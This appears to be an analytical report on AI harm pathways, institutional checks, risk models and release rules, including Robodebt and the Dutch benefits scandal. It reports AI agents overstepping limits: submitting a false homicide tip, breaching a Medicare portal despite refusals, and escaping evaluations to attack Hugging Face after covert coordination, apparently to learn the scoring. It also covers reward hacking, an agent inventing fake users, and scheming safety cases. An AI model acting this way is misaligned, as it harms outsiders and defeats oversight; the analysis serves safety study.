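The other incident began on 18 July, when Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026), an Associated Press report, says the model filled in a form on a police site about unsolved murders, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*.

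The tip went to spam and never reached investigators. Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that the department requires a person to review every tip, so the filter wasn't the only protection. But officials haven't explained why the tip went to spam. If the filter reacted to something about the sender, the same tip sent from a different address might get through.

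The filter kept a false lead away from detectives, but it didn't alert anyone, so it didn't prompt Anthropic to stop the test that had produced the tip. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme did far more damage with far simpler software. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The harm developed in the following way:

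1. The welfare agency compared the income that people had reported with tax records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records gave totals for the year.
2. Where the figures disagreed, the software sent a letter asking the person to explain, sometimes about income from several years earlier. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year. At the scheme's height in 2016, the software sent out about 20,000 letters a week.
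3. If the person didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the software spread the yearly income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt from the average. Staff had once asked employers for the missing records, but now the recipient had to prove the debt wrong.
4. The agency demanded the money, often with a 10% penalty, and passed some debts to private collectors.

Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income is uneven. Suppose someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. The rules reduce the benefit by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. This person earned nothing while on benefits, so they owe nothing. But their average over the year is $1,000 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit by $450 each fortnight and create a false debt of $5,850.

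Officials had many chances to stop. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the law didn't allow debts based on averaging in this way. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled against such debts. The department didn't challenge the rulings in the tribunal's higher division, where decisions would have been public, and kept using averaging to raise debts against other people. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before the government conceded a test case.

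When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of these people may have owed money, but averaging couldn't prove it. The royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt claims.

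The software wasn't AI in the usual sense, because it didn't learn from data. It matched records, divided, and sent letters. It divided correctly, so it would have gotten a perfect score on a test of its arithmetic. The harm came from the officials' decision to treat an average as proof.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case did include a machine-learning system, though it caused only part of the harm. The tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and later checked whether they were entitled to it. A parliamentary committee investigated how the authority recovered these allowances and published its findings in December 2020 as *Unprecedented Injustice*. The government resigned the following month.

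From 2013, a model trained on past cases gave parents' applications a risk score, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the model had used whether applicants were Dutch citizens as an indicator, which was unlawful and discriminatory. Separately, an anti-fraud team investigated childcare agencies and treated whole groups of their customers as suspects. In a 2017 report on one such investigation, the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families.

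Parents who came under suspicion faced much the same path to ruin whether a person or a computer system had selected them. Officials stopped the allowance and asked for proof of the childcare costs. Parents who couldn't prove that they had paid their full share had to repay the whole year's allowance. Suppose childcare cost €10,000, the allowance covered €8,000, and a parent could prove payment of only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. A proportional rule would have reduced the allowance by €160, but the tax authority demanded back all €8,000. If officials also labelled the parent deliberately or grossly negligent, the parent couldn't get an ordinary repayment plan.

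Appeals didn't help most parents, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. In 2017 one of the tax authority's own lawyers advised compensating families from the case that the Ombudsman had criticised, but her superiors didn't act on her advice. The government initially estimated that the scandal had affected about 26,000 parents and has since recognised many more.

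The model mattered because it helped determine, in a discriminatory way, who came under suspicion. A fairer model would have spread the suspicion differently, but the €8,000 demand would have been the same because it came from how officials and judges read the law. Most of what happened in both countries fits CSET's category of integration harms, which come from the way an organisation uses a system.

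### The Medicare portal

The agency that ran Robodebt, now called Services Australia, also runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into Medicare's statistics portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the response from documents the government gave to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
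|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

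OpenAI told the agency about the breach after 83 days, and the portal went offline five days later. OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts" since August, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that this "was not good enough". He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an investigation announced in September was to examine why the government's systems had missed the breach.

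The agency had been slow to respond before. IDM's *Services Australia Privacy Controls Need Work* summarises a national audit that found the agency had processed only 27% of confirmed data breaches on time between July 2019 and June 2025. The auditors also found that it hadn't fully carried out the royal commission's recommendations on data matching.

The breach nevertheless did little damage. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* explains that the portal was a separate, dated system for aggregate statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. The agent had ignored refusals and nobody at the agency had noticed, so it was the earlier decision to keep patient records elsewhere that limited the harm. A similar break-in to a system with patient files could have been very serious, especially if the system had been left open for 88 days.

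### What decides the direction

The police could delete the false tip with almost no effort. A government can refund a wrongly collected debt, but the refund doesn't undo an eviction or a breakdown, and nobody can make a disclosed medical record private again. Institutions can often postpone the irreversible step. If the Dutch tax authority had kept paying the allowance until it finished each investigation, parents would have had time to find their receipts while they could still afford childcare.

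Review helps only while reviewers can keep up. The Australian agency went from 20,000 cases a year to 20,000 letters a week, about a 52-fold increase, and couldn't have given each case the old level of attention without a similar increase in staff. AI could put the same pressure on open-source maintainers. A maintainer with ten hours a week and 20 proposed changes to review can spend half an hour on each. If every contributor adopted AI tools and the number of changes rose to 2.5 times as many, as it did for the developers Demirer and colleagues studied, the maintainer would have to spend only 12 minutes on each or let the backlog grow by 30 a week.

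Appeals are a weak substitute for review, because most people don't use them. If an agency issues 100,000 wrong debts, 5% of the recipients appeal and 90% of those win, 95,500 wrong debts remain. Appeals are much more useful if the agency treats repeated losses as evidence against its method and rechecks the other cases. Robodebt officials had that evidence from 2017 and didn't use it. Dutch parents were even worse off, because the court applied the same harsh rule as the officials.

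Whoever suffers from a mistake has the strongest reason to prevent it. Suppose a proper check costs $40 per case, and one debt in five is wrong and costs the recipient $1,000. Checking 100 cases costs $4,000 and, if the checks are accurate, prevents $20,000 in losses. But an agency that bears none of those losses saves $4,000 by skipping the checks. The Australian government had included Robodebt's expected savings in its budget, while recipients bore the losses from its errors until the courts intervened. By contrast, an open-source maintainer who approves malicious code may lose the trust of the project's users.

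Responsibility for harm that AI agents do to outsiders is still unsettled. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that police hadn't opened an investigation into the Medicare breach and that OpenAI wasn't expected to face consequences. Kwon advised Australian organisations to spend more on protecting their websites. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a regulator that could impose "significant penalties". Such penalties would move some of the cost back to developers.

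These conditions come from five well-known cases, so they are a sensible checklist but don't provide a way to calculate risk. Still, the two cases with the most harm involved the least capable software.

### Whether AI removes the friction

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weaker if AI speeds up the slow steps too. Attackers don't wait for anyone's approval, and some of their delays are already shrinking. HeadTopics reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about 10 hours. That is a politician's summary and may not describe a typical flaw. But Services Australia took about 135 hours to shut the portal after receiving OpenAI's email, so even an attacker much slower than that 10-hour figure could have got in first.

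In response, defenders may have to remove some of the steps that slow their own work. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* advises boards to accept brief outages and the occasional bad software update in return for faster repairs. This trade is reasonable as long as staff can quickly reverse a bad update.

Institutions can also hand their checks to AI. In the software study, people still had to review what agents had written, and this did much to limit releases. A company under pressure to release more could have an AI system do the review. Suppose one AI system makes 1,000 wrong decisions and human reviewers catch 80% of them, leaving 200. An AI reviewer might also catch 80% of the errors in a standard test. But if it came from the same developer and had the same blind spots, it might catch only 20% of the first system's actual errors, leaving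 800. No one could have predicted this from the test score, because the test didn't include the errors that the first system made.

AISI's agent went further and undermined the check by inventing people to support its request. A maintainer who normally trusts a change more when several users want it would need a way to verify that those users exist.

AI can also supply new checks. OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach while searching back through billions of agent runs, more than any human team could read, and it now uses AI models to help with this work. AI could also help an agency find old employment records before it claims a debt, or help a recipient write an appeal. So AI won't necessarily reduce friction overall. The danger is that organisations have an immediate financial reason to speed up approvals, and often a much weaker one to pay for better checks.

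### Testing the checks themselves

Researchers could measure much of this by testing institutions the way they test models. A police department could agree to let outsiders submit harmless false tips, which a coordinator would withdraw before anyone acted on them. The outsiders would submit 10 a week, then 100, then 1,000, and record how many false tips reached investigators and how many genuine tips the staff missed. Open-source projects could volunteer for a similar exercise with marked code that does nothing. If the share of fakes that got through stayed low as the volume grew, that would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. If it rose steeply, friction would be least reliable when AI made attacks easy to mount in large numbers.

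For decisions about individuals, a benefits agency could assign flagged cases at random to human review, AI review, or both. It would keep paying everyone until the review was complete, and independent caseworkers who didn't know the outcome would decide a sample of the cases again. The agency should follow the claimants for at least a year, because a wrong decision corrected in a week does much less harm than one that takes three years and a court case to correct.

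Developers and agencies would also need to report the attempts that a check stopped, including when the error happened and when someone noticed it. Without those reports, researchers can count the checks that failed publicly but not the ones that worked, so they can't estimate how often an institution stops an error before it does harm.

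## Whether harm pathways can be foreseen and estimated

Risk models need many values that nobody has measured well, such as how often an institution stops an error. Critics of pathway modelling worry that modellers may have overlooked some of the ways harm can happen, and that their estimates for the ways they did include may be poor. In the formula for expected harm, an oversight leaves situations x out of the sum, while a poor estimate makes q, p or h wrong for a situation that is included.

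Poor numbers for the included pathways can make the total risk estimate too high or too low, and more data should improve them. Leaving a pathway out can only make the total too low, because it amounts to giving that pathway a value of zero. More data on the other pathways won't reveal the missing one.

### Where nine experts disagreed

Murray and colleagues' study of ransomware attacks on small companies provides the most detailed evidence about the numerical estimates. Its nine human experts, who each made two rounds of estimates, disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the probability that a step would succeed. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed roughly the same.

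One reason the experts agreed more closely on probabilities may be that a probability can't exceed 1. If a step already succeeds 40% of the time, AI can make success at most 2.5 times as likely, but an expert can predict 20 times as many attackers. So the closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean that the experts knew more about the probabilities.

Suppose one expert expects 50 criminal groups to attack once a year each, with a 4% chance of success, and another expects 400 groups with a 6% chance. The first predicts 2 successful attacks a year and the second predicts 24. The number of groups accounts for a factor of 8 in that difference, and the chance of success for a factor of 1.5. A more accurate test of an AI model's hacking skill would do little to narrow the gap, because the experts mostly disagree about how many groups will attack. But across the full set of nine cyber risk models,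 the four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so the number of attackers isn't always the best factor to estimate more precisely first.

Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's average. An expert who disagrees with eight colleagues should usually be less sure. The correlation between range width and distance from the average varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38, so some experts hardly adjusted their ranges. This doesn't prove that they were overconfident, since an outlier could be right. But the simulation gives every expert equal weight, including those whose ranges may be a poor guide to how uncertain they should be.

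Some answers were odd, and in a group of nine, each person's answer makes up a ninth of the result. One expert gave a value about a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. Another gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability.

A few very high values also pulled the experts' average for total damage above the range containing the middle half of the simulated totals. For example, if eight experts expect $50 million of damage and a ninth expects $2 billion, the average is about $267 million, but without the ninth it is $50 million. Nobody can yet tell whether the ninth expert is exaggerating the risk or has noticed something the others missed.

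### What the simulated experts added

The simulated experts in the study by Murray and colleagues gave lower and more confident estimates than the human experts, and disagreed less with each other. The human experts became less certain about the damage as AI ability increased, but the simulated experts did not.

Since one AI model played all five simulated experts, their agreement is weak evidence that they were right. They sometimes predicted that a system able to solve a harder task would help less than one able to solve only easier tasks, although their instructions said that the first system could solve both. Murray and colleagues suggest that the AI may have judged the tasks' difficulty better than they did in their own ranking. It may also have given too much weight to how closely each task resembled the attack.

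Jackson and colleagues raise the further problem that the estimates come from the same kind of system as the one under assessment. Claude Sonnet 4.5's own Cybench score helped define the "state of the art" level, so the model was partly estimating how useful a system like itself would be to criminals. Its low estimates don't mean that it was hiding anything, but if a future model deliberately skewed its answers, modellers would have trouble noticing because they have no true values to compare them with.

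Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, but they have more confidence in comparisons, such as which risk to address first. That confidence is reasonable if the errors are similar in every scenario, but the simulated experts' narrow ranges lowered the totals for some attacks more than others. A company should therefore check a ranking with human experts before using it to reallocate its security budget.

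### Too little evidence for a biological limit

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to use risk models to set minimum safety thresholds for all developers. They followed SaferAI's method but also scaled the result by how easily people can access the model.

For biological weapons, they concluded that the evidence was too thin to support a numerical limit. They still consider the exercise useful because it identifies which evidence is missing. The eight-week laboratory trial with novices illustrates the difficulty, since it couldn't determine whether AI helped them produce a virus. Even a precise answer would have covered only part of the pathway to an attack.

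Developers can't wait for this evidence before deciding on safeguards, so they set biological thresholds without it. Those thresholds may be sensible, but they depend on judgements that Anterola and colleagues couldn't turn into a defensible number.

For cyberattacks they did produce numbers, although they call the inputs their own illustrative assumptions. They start from GovAI's estimate that cybercrime causes $500 billion of damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that, to keep the extra damage from a highly capable model below $1 billion a year, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. This implies roughly $67 billion of extra damage a year if the model were public. The other rows in the table scale their result in proportion to the baseline.

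| Cybercrime damage without AI | Extra damage with public access | Exposure that keeps it below $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $13 billion | 7.5% |
| $500 billion | $67 billion | 1.5% |
| $1 trillion | $133 billion | 0.75% |

Rough numbers can be good enough for a decision when the margin is large. If the other assumptions are right, public access exceeds the limit in every row, so a developer could reject it without knowing the baseline well. But the developer couldn't choose between access controls that cut exposure to 5% and ones that cut it to 1%, because that choice depends on which row is correct.

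The comparison with $1 billion is also inexact, because Anterola and colleagues took that figure from a California law about damage from a single incident, while their own totals cover all attacks in a year.

Although these researchers think thresholds should reflect expected harm, they based their proposed limit for cyber capability on a benchmark result instead of these dollar figures, because outsiders can check the result. The lowest threshold is reached when a model first completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network within a fixed computing budget. No model managed this before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10.

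They also wanted to stop a single lucky run from triggering the rule, so they require the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, one success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero. The extra condition therefore changes nothing, and they would need a higher cutoff to get the protection they wanted.

### Pathways that DeepMind's safety case left out

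Better numbers wouldn't have helped with the gaps that outside reviewers found in a safety case from Google DeepMind. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind published this one in 2025 to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. It is a version of the inability argument:

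1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its situation.
2. Tests indicate that the model lacks these abilities.
3. Therefore it can't cause severe harm.

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested the first step by drawing up their own pathways. Their team of six spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They found several pathways to severe harm that require neither stealth nor awareness, three of which start with an employee's mistake.

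| Where the agent works | Mistake | Possible result | Abilities the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test environment | A researcher gives it a privileged account and open internet access | It takes passwords and sets itself up outside the company's control | Hacking and long-term planning |
| Production software | A reviewer approves its change without seeing that it makes an outage more likely | Cloud services fail for airlines, hospitals and payment companies | Writing code |
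| Search for software flaws | An engineer grants broad access and rushes its repair into use | The repair contains a new flaw, which outsiders exploit | Hacking and writing code |

Harm can also develop gradually, without any single mistake. As an AI system proves reliable, staff give it more of their work and check it less, until nobody understands the software well enough to notice when something goes wrong. This could happen even if the system always tried to do what people wanted. Barrett and colleagues consider it highly plausible in a company without strong oversight.

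They also give two real examples of ordinary errors that did great damage without anyone needing to hide anything. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

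DeepMind had argued that a model would need exceptional stealth to cause severe harm because normal oversight stops people from causing it. CrowdStrike's update, which normal oversight didn't stop, is a much better counterexample than the Knight Capital loss. That loss is too small to count as severe harm under the reviewers' own definition (at least $1 billion or 100 deaths).

DeepMind's main claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", which covers much more than scheming. DeepMind could reply that it was writing only about scheming and that accidents belong in a different safety case. For that reply to work, it would have to limit its claim to scheming, and someone would then have to make a separate argument about accidents. Barrett and colleagues couldn't determine whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make a deployment decision or published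 it only as research.

Some of the reviewers work with SaferAI, which has an interest in showing that pathway analysis is useful, but readers can check their examples. Their own list is also incomplete, since they mention several risks that need more study, including the risk that many copies of a model, each with limited access, could together reach almost everything in a company. They rate their pathways only in words, such as "moderately plausible".

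### The break-ins of 2026

Incidents a few months later were an unplanned test of these lists. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and found that agents meant to be isolated had communicated and coordinated the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation was scored. Models from Anthropic, Meta and Google also entered outside companies' systems during tests, and Anthropic said its evaluations had been misconfigured.

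The agents were able to do this because they could reach real systems from inside a test. If the barrier had held, agents with the same skills and tendency to cheat would not have harmed outsiders.

Benchmarks had already measured parts of this pathway. By April, two models had completed the 32-step network attack, so people knew such agents could be capable hackers. Tests of reward hacking had shown that some models cheat to get a better score. But Cybench, BountyBench and the simulated networks score what an agent does in the test, not whether the surrounding environment can contain it, which depends on how each developer sets up that environment.

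SaferAI's nine cyber models didn't cover the pathway either. Murray and colleagues built every scenario from a human attacker, a target and a method of attack. No criminal was using the agents in the Hugging Face case, just as nobody had told the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal to attack it. The Hugging Face incident therefore didn't fit any of the 560 combinations from which they chose their scenarios. They hadn't failed at what they set out to do, which was to model deliberate misuse. But a developer who treated the nine scenarios as a complete list of cyber risks would have had no reason to check its own test environment.

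Barrett and colleagues came much closer to describing what happened at Hugging Face. In their review, dated 27 April, they describe an agent escaping from an evaluation with open internet access, and separately warn that copies of a model might coordinate. Their example differs from the incident because the agent steals its own developer's passwords and code. But they identify the barrier around the test as a weak point and recognise that the agent wouldn't need to be especially stealthy.

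This is good evidence that careful people can foresee such a pathway, but we can't judge how reliable their foresight is from one success. The review lists many other routes, and a long enough list will match some later event by chance. Anthropic's breaches also went back to April, so the reviewers were describing something that may already have been happening.

A developer also couldn't have used the phrase "moderately plausible" to decide how much to spend on stronger barriers. Agents took unsanctioned action in about 8% of the runs in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercise in July. A modeller can now use that figure as a rough starting point, though it would be a poor estimate for a different test with different models.

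### Why modellers publish uncertain numbers

Murray and colleagues publish their uncertain estimates so that other experts can correct them. A capability threshold depends on many of the same guesses, which people can't correct if they see only the threshold.

Suppose one adviser wants extra safeguards when a model scores 45% on a hacking test, and another would wait until it scores 60%. They may argue about the test without realising that one expects 50 criminal groups to use the model and the other expects 400. If they had written down a risk model, they would know to look for evidence about the number of groups.

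This only helps if someone does the correcting.

Published numbers can also mislead readers who remember the figure but forget the accompanying warning. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that when experts review a finished model, their estimates may drift towards the model's. Having several experts build models separately would reduce this problem but cost more.

The same reasoning partly applies to missing pathways. Outsiders could find the gaps in DeepMind's safety case because DeepMind had published its argument. But numbers help little with a new kind of attack, because if nobody has ever attempted it, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it has no effect. Murray and colleagues say that entirely new threats would require a different method.

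### Open questions about validation

Insurers can compare a model of flood damage with flood records. No such records exist for the AI catastrophes that worry risk modellers, because those catastrophes haven't happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. At a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts, participants discussed what to do without such records.

Cyberattacks are frequent, but the data on them are hard to use. Reports of damage vary widely between sources, and the databases that track software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped an attacker. As more criminals use AI for routine work, it will also become harder to find attacks carried out without AI for comparison. Modellers may then have to rely on experiments with volunteers to measure how much AI helps attackers.

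There is no accepted rule for how many scenarios are enough. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current estimates may therefore be lower bounds on the total risk. A lower bound can't show that a system is safe, but it can show that one is too dangerous, because if the risk from five pathways already exceeds the limit, finding a sixth won't change the decision.

The total from SaferAI's models may not be a lower bound. The models leave out pathways, which lowers the total, but they also assume that defences don't improve and that every attacker has full access, which raises it. Without knowing the size of these errors, nobody can say whether the total is too low or too high.

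Adding detail to a risk model doesn't always improve it. A model with 5 uncertain inputs has 10 pairs of inputs that might be related, and a model with 10 inputs has 45. Most risk models treat the inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Estimating these relationships requires data that modellers rarely have, and some workshop participants thought a simpler model would often be more reliable.

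Jackson and colleagues propose several partial checks. Modellers can change one input at a time to see whether the conclusion holds, which shows where a mistake would matter most. They can also compare a single step with a controlled trial. For example, the laboratory trial would count against a risk model that assumed mid-2025 AI made novices four times as likely to complete a typical laboratory task, because the upper end of the trial's interval was 2.62. Modellers can also record their assumptions and review them whenever a much more capable system or a new type of attack appears.

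Another proposal is to build several risk models with different structures. If their estimates of the damage in dollars differ but the same safeguard prevents the most damage in all of them, a developer can still choose that safeguard. This result would be weaker evidence if the models relied on the same experts or data, since they could all contain the same mistake.

### Scoring the forecasts

Modellers could test their estimates by publishing dated forecasts and letting an independent group score them. Each forecast would have to cover something observable, such as the number of ransomware attacks on small companies next year or the losses from them, and name the data source in advance. Anterola and colleagues note that the FBI received reports of $16.6 billion in cybercrime losses in 2024, about a thirtieth of the $500 billion estimate for the whole world, so a modeller who could choose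 the source afterwards could make almost any forecast look accurate.

The group would compare the forecasts with a simple one that continues the recent trend. If the risk models did no better over several years, their extra detail wouldn't be worth the extra work. The group should also check how often the forecast ranges contain the true value. If 20 forecasts had well-calibrated 90% ranges, about 18 of the ranges should contain it. If only 12 did, that would suggest the experts were overconfident, although one unexpected event could make several forecasts miss in the same year.

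Total losses don't show how much AI contributed, so the group would also need investigators to check a random sample of attacks for AI use. Modellers could then predict which types of attack will grow most as AI improves. SaferAI's models already imply a ranking, with the largest early increase in phishing. If phishing losses grew no faster than losses from lower-ranked attacks, that would be evidence against the ranking, unless defences against phishing had improved much more than defences against the other attacks.

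Estimating how many pathways have been missed requires a different test. Two teams could independently list pathways for the same system. Suppose one team finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The first team found 10 of the second team's 15, or two-thirds. If it found the same share of all pathways, there are about 30 in total, of which the two teams together found 25. The true number is probably higher, because both teams will tend to think of the obvious pathways.

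The lists would then stay fixed, and outsiders would record whether a pathway on either list had described each later incident. Outsiders would also count the listed pathways that never led to an incident, so that a team couldn't get a good score by listing everything it could imagine. They could first try this method on the break-ins of 2026, using only lists published before those incidents.

People will hopefully never have enough data to score forecasts of the worst disasters. They can still score forecasts of the earlier steps, such as how often agents try to leave a test environment and how often its barriers stop them. If a risk model is repeatedly wrong about those steps, a developer shouldn't rely on its estimate of the disaster.

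## Which evidence decides whether a system is released

Scoring a risk model's forecasts takes years, but a company with a finished AI model usually wants to release it within weeks. Lawmakers and companies have therefore had to decide what counts as enough evidence before anyone knows which kind predicts harm best. Most of their rules call for both test scores and some account of how harm could happen, but are much less clear about what a company should do when the two conflict.

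### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause severe harm across the Union. As Prandi, Suriani and colleagues explain in *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), a model usually falls into this group because of the amount of computing power that went into training it. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which asks them to take these steps for each systemic risk:

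1. Describe scenarios in which the harm could occur (Measure 2.2).
2. Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, which can include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and uplift studies (Measure 3.2).
3. Model the risk, building on the scenarios and the other evidence (Measure 3.3).
4. Estimate how probable and how severe the harm is (Measure 3.4).
5. Compare the results with risk tiers and decide whether the risk is acceptable (Commitment 4).

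Measures 3.3 and 3.4 require much of what risk modellers want, except that a provider can give its risk estimate in words, such as "moderate". The provider has to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and can add propensities or risk estimates. It can therefore model the whole pathway to harm and still base its limit on a test score alone.

Suppose a provider sets a limit of 60% on a hacking test and its new AI model scores 55%, but the provider's own risk model predicts a sharp rise in damage because many more criminals have started using its products. If the provider calls the risk acceptable because the score is below the limit, the European Commission would have to argue that the limit was too high, which is harder than showing that a model exceeded it.

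The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

### What popular benchmarks leave out

Prandi and colleagues checked how much of the evidence for the Code could come from popular public benchmarks. They collected 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of them chosen from those that leading developers reported. An AI judge sorted the questions by the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. Human experts labelled a sample of 597 to check the judge's work.

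On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions were about the tendency to hallucinate and 31.2% were about unreliable performance. None of the six benchmarks tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, the capabilities most closely connected with losing control of a system.

The choice of benchmarks helps explain the zero. About 59% of the questions came from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and an exam question can't show whether a model would evade human oversight. Prandi and colleagues also left out coding and mathematics benchmarks. Their result is good evidence that a provider can't comply with the Code by running popular benchmarks, but it doesn't show that providers had no better tests.

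The 61.6% is harder to interpret. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, supplied 30% of the questions, but hallucination and unreliability together account for 92.8% of the average. Unless a question could count towards several categories, the judge must have classified many of BBQ's questions as irrelevant or placed them in a category other than bias.

Developers have since filled part of the gap with their own tests. OpenAI used five tests of AI self-improvement on GPT-6.2, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In one, the model has to find out why a research experiment failed, and in another it has to reduce the time it takes to train a small language model. OpenAI also tests whether a model can evade monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Regulators would need OpenAI's help to repeat some of these tests, since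 one uses logs of the company's failed experiments and another runs on the company's own chip.

### American laws and the incentive to promise less

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators took part. They don't have to hire an independent auditor. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish their safety protocols, and they must report safety incidents within 72 hours.

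A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation in California. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A clear limit on a score would make violations easier to prove, because a court can check "we will pause if the model scores above 60%" much more easily than "we will pause if the risk is unacceptable".

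That clarity gives a company's lawyers a reason to avoid exact promises. Some companies now have one document for the law and another for their own decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules. It also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. The risk assessments in the new framework apply to models released to the public. In some cases OpenAI also applies them to models it uses internally, but only for risks that arise when a model gets round human oversight.

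Anthropic has similarly split its commitments between two documents. In an exchange reported in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for creating a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal use. A company may well follow its stricter document, but regulators can enforce the weaker one much more easily.

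The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary. President Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### What companies commit themselves to

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at SaferAI, graded the frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria in 2025. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The team also calculated the score a company would get if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion.

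| Part of the framework | Median company | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Companies could improve their governance a great deal by copying one another, for instance by naming an executive responsible for risk. Copying would help less with risk analysis, because there are parts of it that no company does well. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and they often used words like "severe" instead of a measurable limit.

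Stelling and colleagues graded what the companies promise in their documents. A company may do more or less than it promises, so the grades don't show how safe it is. The researchers adapted their criteria from a risk-management framework that one of them, Siméon Campos of SaferAI, helped to write. A company that relies on tests and never estimates the probability of harm will do badly on some of these criteria even if its tests are good.

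The finding about wording is easier to check. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, including a pause in development. It is also unclear who makes the final decision. A reader of such a framework couldn't predict how the company would respond to a dangerous test result.

### Safety cases

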